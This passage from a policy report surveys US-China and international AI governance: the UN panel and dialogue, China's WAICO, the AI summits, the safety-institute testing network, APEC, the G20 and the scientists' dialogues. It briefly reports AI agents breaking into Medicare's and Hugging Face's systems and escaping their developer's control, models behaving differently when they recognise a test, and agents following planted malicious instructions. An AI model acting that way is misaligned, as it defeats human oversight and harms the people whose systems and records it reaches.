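|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | An annual report, quarterly digests and extra reports on new risks | The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and it presented its first report in July 2026 |
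| Policy dialogue | Two meetings a year, where governments could also share information on serious incidents | Meets once a year; first session in July 2026, second due in May 2027 |
| AI standards exchange | A register of definitions and standards, and a forum to find gaps | The UN's telecommunications agency and its partners opened a database of AI standards in 2025 |
| Capacity development network | Linked centres that offer training, data and compute | The 2025 resolution relies on existing UN programmes; it is unclear whether a separate network is operating |
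| Global fund for AI | Money for shared compute, data and testing tools in poorer countries | Guterres has called for a fund; it is unclear whether it has any money |
| Global AI data framework | Common definitions and standards for training data | Governments gave the wider subject of data governance to a UN working group |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | A small office that reports to the secretary-general | The UN opened an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in 2025, which covers more than AI |

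The panel and the dialogue, the two recommendations that have gone furthest, are also cheap. They run on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, while a fund or a network of computing centres would need new money. Yet governments most want capacity-building, meaning training and equipment. *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that they were the only group to rank it first in consultations before the first dialogue, while most other groups put safety first.

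### From consensus to a vote

In 2024, the United States and China still co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the UN General Assembly, which adopted both without a vote. The American resolution, in March, was about safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one, in July, was about helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Neither was binding, so each government risked little by supporting the other's. The Biden administration backed the Chinese text even though it also called for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase Beijing could use against American export controls.

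That September, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy in which they decided to create the scientific panel and the dialogue. The compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future. The Assembly adopted the whole package without a vote after setting aside a Russian amendment, so neither the United States nor China had to take a position on the AI passages alone.

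The UN General Assembly set out the rules for the panel and the dialogue in a resolution of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which limits both to non-military AI. The panel has 40 members, with no more than two from any country, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. They assess existing research and publish one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The dialogue brings together governments, companies and others for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and ends with a summary by its two chairs.

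This was weaker than the Advisory Body's proposal, which called for governments to meet twice a year and share information about AI incidents that overwhelmed their own agencies. The resolution provided for one meeting a year and left out incidents. A global arrangement similar to the warning channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in 2026 was thus under discussion two years earlier, but governments would have used it to share information at scheduled meetings, not to send urgent alerts.

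Trump had been in office for seven months when the Assembly adopted the resolution, again without a vote. The UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, records no American comment on the AI text. At the same session, the American delegate demanded a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. The United States could have done the same with the AI resolution, so it probably saw little harm in the text at that point. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that negotiates together with China, presented China's position. Its speaker said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but would not give up its demand for help with capacity-building.

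The American position hardened in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

On 12 February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's members, and this time the United States insisted on a vote. The appointments passed by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and stay away from technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

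China voted in favour and asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Newsday reported that America's European and Asian allies also voted in favour. Ukraine's delegate supported the panel and objected only to the expert Russia had nominated, so its abstention was unrelated to the American argument.

The United States had objected to the UN's role in general, which changing the panel's members would not address. It had objected to the panel itself "as currently constituted", so it might accept a different one. Less than two years after sponsoring the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, the United States was telling the UN to leave the subject alone.

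### The first dialogue, July 2026

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), it was the first international forum on AI where all 193 UN members sat together with companies, scientists and campaign groups.

The panel, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report there. It estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also finds that the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicize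 the panel's evidence.

The United States sent a low-level representative, Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. China sent its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, who said the UN should be the main channel and that the dialogue should focus on capacity-building. He added that countries had the right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). In practice, this means a right to buy Chinese AI without American pressure.

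As these reports describe them, the two speeches contained little about the dangers of frontier models. Most of the discussion of those dangers came from the panel and Guterres. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that Guterres called for a system of global governance and said any agreement must be "worthy of global trust".

Specialists who discussed the session at a private meeting later that month were fairly positive about it, according to Tanner and colleagues. Several valued the panel's report because it extended the UN's debate beyond capacity-building to safety. Others found the discussion abstract and pointed out that the panel has a three-year term, while the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session. The General Assembly may decide the future of both when it reviews the Global Digital Compact.

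### The Security Council briefing

At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, China warned against letting the technology become a "runaway horse", while the American delegation was worried about censorship and repression, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump received Xi at the White House, France brought Bengio and the heads of three AI companies before the council.

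Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, asked for "narrow" agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He also wanted common standards for testing models and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

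Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, called for stronger standards on disclosing incidents but was more worried about a few companies and countries having all the power. He said his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

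Kratsios replied that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and that the council should help countries share good practices rather than set up "a global regulatory scheme". The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that Britain and France also wanted more than companies' own rules, and that France called for an international framework to regulate AI.

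By the end of that week, the United States and China had agreed to create an incident channel, which resembles Amodei's reporting system but has only two members. Washington evidently accepts some forms of international cooperation on AI risks, but it objects to rules and to giving the UN a role in making them.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China's proposals date from October 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles. It calls for human control of AI, testing based on a system's level of risk and a stronger voice for developing countries. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and the use of technological monopolies to cut other countries off from AI, language that in Chinese statements usually refers to American policy. The initiative supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

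China eventually created the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, when he warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported that Chinese officials described it as a "useful supplement" to the UN. That autumn, Xi promoted the idea at a Pacific summit in South Korea, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions.

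On 16 July 2026, nine days after the UN dialogue ended, 29 countries signed the organisation's founding agreement. The organisation aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). It will be based in Shanghai and follow the principles of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

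WAICO is legally an independent organisation of states (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). The signatories became founding members when they signed, but such agreements usually also need ratification, and it is unclear how many countries have ratified. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more countries had acceded by early August, when the organisation was still working out its leadership and governance.

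The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that WAICO's founders include 10 African and 12 Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. China is the only founder whose companies build models close to the frontier. WAICO gives developing countries a venue, but it cannot settle anything about frontier AI between the US and China because the US is not a member.

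The benefits of membership are clearer than the obligations. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that, alongside the launch, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. He also promised centres where China would work with groups such as the African Union on using AI. The published summaries of the agreement describe aims and principles but no limits on how members develop or release AI.

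Some specialists at the July meeting dismissed WAICO as an "optics exercise" with few senior signatories, no Western members and few African ones. The last point is unfair, since African countries make up about a third of the founders. A better criticism is that WAICO lacks clear commitments, though this applies equally to the UN dialogue. WAICO has a practical advantage over the dialogue because a government is willing to pay for it.

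Washington seems to have said little in public about WAICO, but it had already made clear in its AI Action Plan that it wanted to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. In December 2025 it also launched its own grouping, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI equipment among friendly countries. By the end of June 2026, Pax Silica had 24 signatories, and 34 countries had joined the United States in a statement favouring AI growth.

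Pax Silica is older than WAICO and has a different purpose, so it is more a rival than a response. But Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, which suggests that at least some governments see no need to choose between them.

### The case for including everyone

Frontier AI affects people in countries that have no frontier developers of their own and no say over those elsewhere. The American agent that entered Medicare's systems in June 2026 could have reached Australians' records. In the same month, the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, which forced the company to restrict foreigners' access to them. Even Pax Silica members have since asked Washington for reassurance that they can keep using American models, according to Tanner and colleagues. A deal between Washington and Beijing would protect other countries only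 where their interests matched those of the two powers.

If the United States and China agreed to limit some dangerous kind of training, they would also need other countries to enforce the limit, because a developer could move the work to a country outside the agreement. Chinese companies already rent chips abroad, and anyone can copy an open-weight model to a server in a third country. Other countries would be more willing to enforce rules they had helped to write. The Advisory Body similarly argued that rules must span the globe to prevent a "race to the bottom" on safety.

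The United States objects that a universal body would centralise control of a technology it does not understand and slow down the country that is ahead. This is wrong about the present UN bodies, because the panel cannot make recommendations and the dialogue is only a forum for discussion. The worry has some basis for the future, since Guterres wants a global system, the Advisory Body discussed what might justify an agency with enforcement powers, and China and the Group of 77 have a comfortable majority in the General Assembly. But the Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding, a treaty would not bind the United States without its consent, and the United States has a veto in the Security Council, so it is hard to see how the UN could take control of American companies against Washington's will.

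A better objection is that 193 governments are slow and mostly have priorities other than safety. They ranked capacity-building above it. They could easily spend two days a year on training and data centres, which would be worthwhile but would do little about an escaped AI agent.

The Montreal Protocol suggests a way round this. About two dozen countries signed it in 1987, including the main producers of the chemicals, and every UN member eventually joined. For AI, the United States and China would have to go first. The specialists at the July meeting also thought the General Assembly would achieve little unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models.

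### What each body has the power to do

The table applies the five tests to the UN bodies and to WAICO.

| Body | Authority | Continuity | Subject | Obligation | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Body | None; members spoke for themselves | Finished its work in 2024 | AI in general, including loss of control | None | None |
| Scientific panel | None; members serve in a personal capacity | Members' terms run to February 2029 | Includes frontier risks, but not military AI | None | Reviews research but cannot inspect anyone |
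| Global dialogue | Governments attend but decide nothing | One more session, in May 2027 | Safety is one of several topics; no military AI | None | None |
| Security Council | Can bind all UN members, subject to five vetoes | Permanent, but AI comes up only occasionally | Threats to international peace | None on AI so far | None on AI so far |
| WAICO | Governments are members; its powers are unsettled | Permanent seat; leadership unsettled in August 2026 | Mostly development and access, with safety among its aims | None known | None known |

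Of these bodies, only the Security Council can impose obligations on the United States and China, and either country could veto them. Both supported such obligations in 2004, when the council unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which requires every country to outlaw the making of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other private groups. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons could build on that resolution, because most of what the ban would forbid is already illegal. A new resolution could require governments to make developers test models for this danger before releasing them. Kratsios's answer in September suggests that the United States would veto it, although Bessent expects to discuss testing with China.

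## The AI summits, safety institutes, APEC and the G20

American and Chinese officials have also discussed AI at a series of international summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Both countries attend the yearly leaders' meetings of APEC, an economic forum for the Pacific Rim, and the G20, a forum for the largest economies. The AI summits, APEC and the G20 have all produced joint texts on AI, but the Bletchley text is the only one signed by both countries that deals directly with the dangers of frontier models.

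### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first AI summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, two weeks before Biden and Xi met at Woodside. He invited China despite objections from members of his own party. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and acknowledges that nobody fully understands what these models can do. The signatories agreed to identify shared risks, study them together and develop their own policies.

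On the second day of the 2023 Bletchley summit, Sunak gathered a smaller group of governments and companies, which agreed that states should help test new models before and after release. The United States joined this agreement, the summit's main practical step, but China did not. Although people usually cite the summit as a success, China signed only its statement on the dangers of AI.

| Summit | American delegation | Chinese delegation | Who signed the main text | Promise on frontier risks |
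|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Both | Identify shared risks, study them together and keep meeting |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Took part in the leaders' and ministers' sessions | Took part in the ministers' session only | The United States | Work towards common thresholds for severe risk |
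| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing | China | Nothing new; the text notes earlier voluntary commitments |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser | A lower-level delegation than in Paris | Both | Nothing specific; general support for secure and trustworthy AI |
| Next summit, Geneva, planned for 2027 | Not announced | Not announced | – | – |

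The Seoul summit opened a week after the US–China talks in Geneva. The leaders' session was mostly for the G7 and a few close partners. China joined only on the second day, when ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work out when a model's risks become severe, for example when it could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. China did not sign and gave no detailed public explanation. It may have objected to a text that a smaller group had largely shaped, since it wants the UN to lead on such rules.

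France then shifted the summits' focus away from safety. President Emmanuel Macron wanted investment in French AI, and safety became part of "trust", one of five themes alongside jobs, culture, public services and international governance. Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI. British officials said it was too vague on global governance and did not deal seriously enough with national security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity because it had neglected the dangers of AI.

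India's theme of "impact" moved the series further towards development. The Indian government invited many more countries and wanted to discuss computing power, training and AI in local languages, which matter more to most of those countries than how a few American and Chinese models behave. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, signed the New Delhi declaration. It contained no concrete commitments, and the news agency AFP reported criticism that it was too generic to protect the public. Kratsios told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

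The change of theme made it easier for both countries to sign in New Delhi, because little in the text could constrain either of them. Bletchley remains the usual example because its declaration is the only summit text that both governments signed and that describes frontier risks in any detail. Its value today is limited because it created no duties beyond further discussion and the US administration that signed it has left office.

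The summits moved away from safety in large part because they included more participants and the hosts had their own interests. The American position changed because Trump returned to office. Recent events may push the next summit, in Switzerland, back toward safety. The New Delhi summit took place a few weeks before Mythos alarmed Washington and Beijing, and several months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Swiss hosts will find it harder to treat such risks as hypothetical.

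### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. Eleven of the 20 are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Three are Chinese. Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

The companies promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. Each framework would explain how the company assesses its models, the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and how the company will keep risks below that level. A company would not develop or release a model if it could not do so.

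These promises are more precise than anything the governments signed, because they set a fixed deadline and outsiders could check whether a framework existed. In early 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had published one, none of them Chinese. It is unclear whether Z.ai has published a comparable framework since. The American record was better but incomplete. Each company also set its own thresholds, so a published framework could still be weak.

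Z.ai matters most here because it made GLM-5.2, one of China's strongest open-weight models. An open-weight model cannot be recalled once it is released, so Z.ai has more reason to decide on limits before release than companies that keep their models closed.

Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, but the US Commerce Department still put it on its trade blacklist in January 2025, alleging that it had helped modernize China's armed forces. The blacklisting was unrelated to the commitments, but other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that joining such a pledge brings little benefit. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign at Seoul, though both joined a separate set of Chinese safety commitments in December 2024.

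### A shared scientific report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report. It reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies. Yoshua Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, leads the report. His team published an interim version for the Seoul summit, a first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026.

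About a hundred experts contribute to each edition, and the participating governments nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts. For the first full edition, China nominated Zeng Yi, who had served on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, computer scientists at Tsinghua University, were among that edition's senior advisers. The American contributors included Alondra Nelson, Percy Liang of Stanford and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Experts from both countries worked on the same description of the risks, though they did not have to agree with every sentence.

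The second edition found that models increasingly behave differently when they recognize a test, which makes it harder to judge them before release. American and Chinese testers both face this problem and can discuss it without revealing a secret model.

But the American government's support has weakened. According to Time magazine, the United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to endorse the final report, while China, Britain and the EU supported it. American scientists still took part. The report can give the two governments a common set of facts, but Washington may not accept it as a starting point for negotiations.

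### How the institutes test together

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments soon set up their own. In November 2024, ten members met in San Francisco to found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The American institute was the network's first chair.

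The network's early joint exercises were mainly about testing methods. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and found that small differences in method could change the results. For instance, if one tester allows one attempt at a task and another allows five, their scores for the same model will differ.

The second exercise, led by Singapore, tested two open-weight models in ten languages for five kinds of harm, including privacy violations and violent crime. The institutes translated a common set of prompts, gave them to both models and used another AI model to judge whether each answer was safe. People who spoke the languages then reviewed the answers to find the automatic judge's mistakes. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and the automatic judge was not reliable enough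 to use without human review.

Mandarin was one of the ten languages, although no institute from mainland China took part. A third exercise, in 2025, tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks.

In December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety", which Britain and the United States had removed from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. The technical work has changed less than the names suggest, since members still compare ways of testing advanced models.

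China is outside the network for several reasons. The group grew out of the Seoul leaders' session, which China did not attend, and its American founders saw it as cooperation among partners. China also had no obvious body to represent it. CnAISDA, its counterpart to the safety institutes, launched around the Paris summit in February 2025, three months after the San Francisco meeting. By then the Trump administration was in office and had little interest in including China. It is unclear whether Beijing has ever asked to join.

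### CAISI and CnAISDA

CAISI and CnAISDA would be natural partners for the exchange on testing that Scott Bessent described in November, but they are very different organizations. CAISI, a government office, has agreements with American developers that let it examine some models before release. CnAISDA links existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. In 2025, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment concluded that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions, and that its members did the technical work separately.

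There appears to be no public record of a formal agreement, a regular meeting or a joint test between the US and Chinese AI safety institutes. Staff may have met at conferences or in unofficial talks, which would not require an announcement.

Evaluators in each country already test the other's models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloads Chinese open-weight models and tests them without their developers' help. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek found that agents built on the company's models were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published its own risk tests of both Chinese and American models. The two sides could therefore compare results with little risk to their secrets.

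CAISI's mandate makes such a meeting awkward. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute in June 2025, he told it to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A Chinese official could easily see an offer to compare tests as a way to collect evidence against Chinese companies. An American official might worry that CnAISDA's members would pass what they learned to Chinese developers, since the Shanghai laboratory builds its own models.

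Both sides could start by giving the same hacking tasks to an old open-weight model from a third country and working out why their scores differed, much as the network's members did with Llama. This would reveal little about either side's best systems, but it would help each judge how far to trust the other's test reports. CAISI would still need political approval for the exchange from an administration whose main dialogue with China runs through a different department.

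### APEC in Shenzhen

APEC has 21 members, which it calls economies because Hong Kong and Taiwan belong too. Its agreements are voluntary and non-binding, and every member has to accept the wording, according to City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026). Washington and Beijing can therefore each veto any sentence on AI.

APEC leaders adopted the APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030 in Gyeongju, South Korea, in November 2025. Business Recorder (2025) reports that Trump left before the summit, but the text still needed US consent. The text opens with AI's potential for innovation, productivity and economic growth (APEC, 2025).

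China chaired APEC in 2026 and put AI on the agenda throughout the year. In July, ministers meeting in Chengdu adopted a statement supporting open-source AI with suitable security safeguards, according to a summary by the civil society project CADE, *APEC adopts regional AI agenda focused on connectivity, skills, and trusted AI*. That passage comes close to addressing frontier safety because China's strongest models are open-weight, but the word "suitable" lets each member choose its own safeguards. APEC (2026) reported that participants at a separate forum in Chengdu issued a statement listing secure development among four priorities.

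By August, China had also proposed that the leaders adopt an outcome on AI at the November summit, according to APEC's *Senior Officials Push for Practical Outcomes as Economic Pressures Mount* (2026). On 16 November, senior officials discussed China's proposal for a statement on the digital economy, AI and human well-being. The proposal called for wider use of AI and for action against the risks of unsafe development, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad.

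The next day, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' meetings, announced that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI (AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, 2026). He did not explain what they had agreed on (Stan, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says*, 2026).

Taiwan's delegation told reporters that China had hoped to settle the APEC leaders' text that evening, but members were still arguing over concepts and wording, including "AI" and "SI". 聯合新聞網's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026) reports the delegation's warning that the disagreement was not only between the United States and China. APEC members often negotiate until the last minute, so the delay alone is not evidence of a serious dispute over AI.

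On 19 November, the leaders adopted a statement on jobs and prosperity. Its official title, given in Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026), contains neither disputed term. In the full Chinese text, printed in Xinhua's *聚焦APEC丨亚太经合组织关于亚太地区新兴技术促进就业和繁荣的声明* (2026), AI appears only in the name of the 2025 initiative. The leaders promise training for workers, help for small companies and better matching of people to jobs. They mention safety only when discussing working conditions, and leave the follow-up mainly to APEC's working group on human resources.

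The Chinese proposal seems to have become this statement, since both concern using technology to improve people's lives. If so, negotiators removed the passage on unsafe AI and most references to AI. There is no published account of who asked for the change. The United States had an obvious reason to object to the word "AI", but other members may have wanted a narrower text about employment.

The leaders' main document, the Shenzhen Outlook, does little more. It commends APEC's efforts to "advance discussions" through work such as the AI initiative, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026), a Paraguayan report that notes AI regulation had been expected to feature prominently. The four-year framework that the leaders welcomed is about digital trade, although City News Service describes the Outlook as a four-year roadmap for AI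 governance.

In one sentence of the Outlook, the leaders encourage members to address data breaches, online scams and "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes", as quoted in *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime* by TASS, a Russian state agency. The English sentence does not mention AI, although TASS's headline does, as do the paraphrases in the Taiwanese report and the Russian magazine Profile. The phrase can cover deliberate misuse of AI, but not an agent that escapes its developer's control by accident, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

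The result shows that a host can achieve little on AI in a forum that works by consensus. Although China could choose the meetings and write the first drafts, it could not get the leaders to endorse even a general sentence about unsafe development. On the same day, in the same city, Trump and Xi apparently agreed in private on human involvement in military decisions, which was easier than getting 21 delegations to agree on terms.

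### The G20 in Miami

The G20's members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its leaders, including Trump and Xi, endorsed non-binding AI principles in Osaka in June 2019, drawing on those of the OECD. They include a general statement that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their use. The US and China had therefore endorsed a text on AI safety four years before Bletchley, but it predates ChatGPT and was not written for frontier models.

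The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and will host the leaders' summit at Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December. As of early December, the summit had not yet taken place.

Trump's agenda for the 2026 G20 summit was to cut "burdensome regulations", make energy affordable and pioneer "new technologies", according to TRT World's *Trump announces Miami will host 2026 G20 summit*. Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales* reports that his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, later mentioned AI as one of the technologies changing the world economy. The Americans reduced the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* lists innovation in AI and advanced manufacturing as the third of three main topics, after deregulation and energy.

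A text on AI from the Miami summit would therefore probably be about growth, investment and deregulation. It could also mention security, because the State Department has named economic growth and security as the summit's subjects, according to 1news.az's *U.S. State Department names topics of G20 leaders' summit in Miami* (2026). But the department did not connect security with frontier AI.

Bessent is the most direct link between the G20 and the bilateral talks. Trump assigned him to draw up the summit's programme, and he also leads the AI dialogue with He Lifeng. Whatever the G20 agrees, he could use the summit to meet Chinese officials about the incident channel or model testing. The planned meeting between Trump and Xi is more likely to produce news on frontier AI than the leaders' declaration.

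The Miami guest list also shows how much power a host has. The United States excluded South Africa throughout its G20 presidency, although South Africa is a member. Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) reports that the United States also did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, who usually attend, though it expects delegations from 34 countries. If an AI agreement relied on the G20 for monitoring, the next host might have no interest in the subject or might refuse to admit one of the parties.

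### The five tests

APEC and the G20 have the most authority of these forums because presidents attend and can commit their governments. The ministers and vice presidents at the AI summits could make political promises, but the declarations they signed had no legal force. CAISI could agree on a testing method with a foreign partner but could not commit the United States to stop anything, and CnAISDA has even less authority.

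The economic forums also have the most reliable schedules. APEC has hosts arranged for years ahead, starting with Vietnam in 2027, and a permanent secretariat in Singapore. The AI summits have found a new host each time so far, but they have no permanent staff to follow up on what earlier hosts agreed. In all three settings the host can give frontier AI a low priority, as France did in Paris. The institute network has staff and repeats its tests, so a change of host affects its technical work less, but China is not a member.

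The Bletchley and Seoul summits clearly addressed the risks of frontier AI. The Paris and New Delhi summits gave these risks much less attention, and the 2026 APEC texts leave them out. The G20's agenda for Miami treats AI mainly as an opportunity.

None of these forums has created an obligation between the United States and China. Companies made the most specific promises, at the Seoul summit, and no government agreed to penalize a company that broke them.

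The institutes have made the most progress on checking, because they can test what a model does instead of relying on its developer's description. CAISI can test a Chinese open-weight model without China's permission, but not a closed one that a company keeps on its own servers. It also has no agreed limit against which to judge the results.

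## Talks between scientists, scholars and companies

In unofficial talks, Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on specific limits for AI systems, while the US and Chinese governments have agreed on such limits only for weapons. Unofficial talks have also been far more regular than official ones. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of discussions on AI since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, June 2026). When that paper was published, the two governments had held one round of talks dedicated to AI.

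### Hosts, donors and guests

Research institutes usually host unofficial talks, and foundations often pay for them. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders of the think tank's talks with Tsinghua, held in neutral countries. Private money keeps such talks going when the governments are not speaking, but the talks could end if a donor lost interest.

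The participants are mostly professors and think-tank scholars, with some company researchers and former officials. Colin Kahl, who has led the American team in the Brookings talks, was Biden's under secretary of defence for policy. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has signed several of the scientists' statements.

Hosts tend to publish only what the participants agreed on. Some meetings follow the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, used this rule for a July 2025 workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination. The workshop's co-hosts included the Carnegie Endowment and two Tsinghua centres, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

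Participants try to reach officials by publishing papers, briefing former colleagues or presenting their conclusions in person. During the same week in Shanghai, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the 24-person Politburo. AI safety was on the agenda, but the official summary does not specify which risks they discussed.

Leading AI companies also met privately with Chinese experts in the months before March 2024, according to Today in the Markets. Outsiders cannot judge such meetings without a published statement or a list of participants.

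### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The non-profit Safe AI Forum organises the series, which had held five meetings by mid-2026, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The table compares the participants' proposals. The names of the first four meetings come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

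| Meeting | Limits | Ways to check or enforce them | Signatories include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line; no list of red lines | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, monitoring of large data centres | The four founders; Ed Felten of Princeton |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines | Registration of models and training runs; international audits of national rules | Hinton; Fu Ying; Zhang Peng, head of Zhipu |
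| Venice, September 2024 | The Beijing red lines, plus earlier warning thresholds | Proof of safety before release; ways for states to check one another's claims | Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland; Tang Jie of Zhipu; Sam Bowman of Anthropic |
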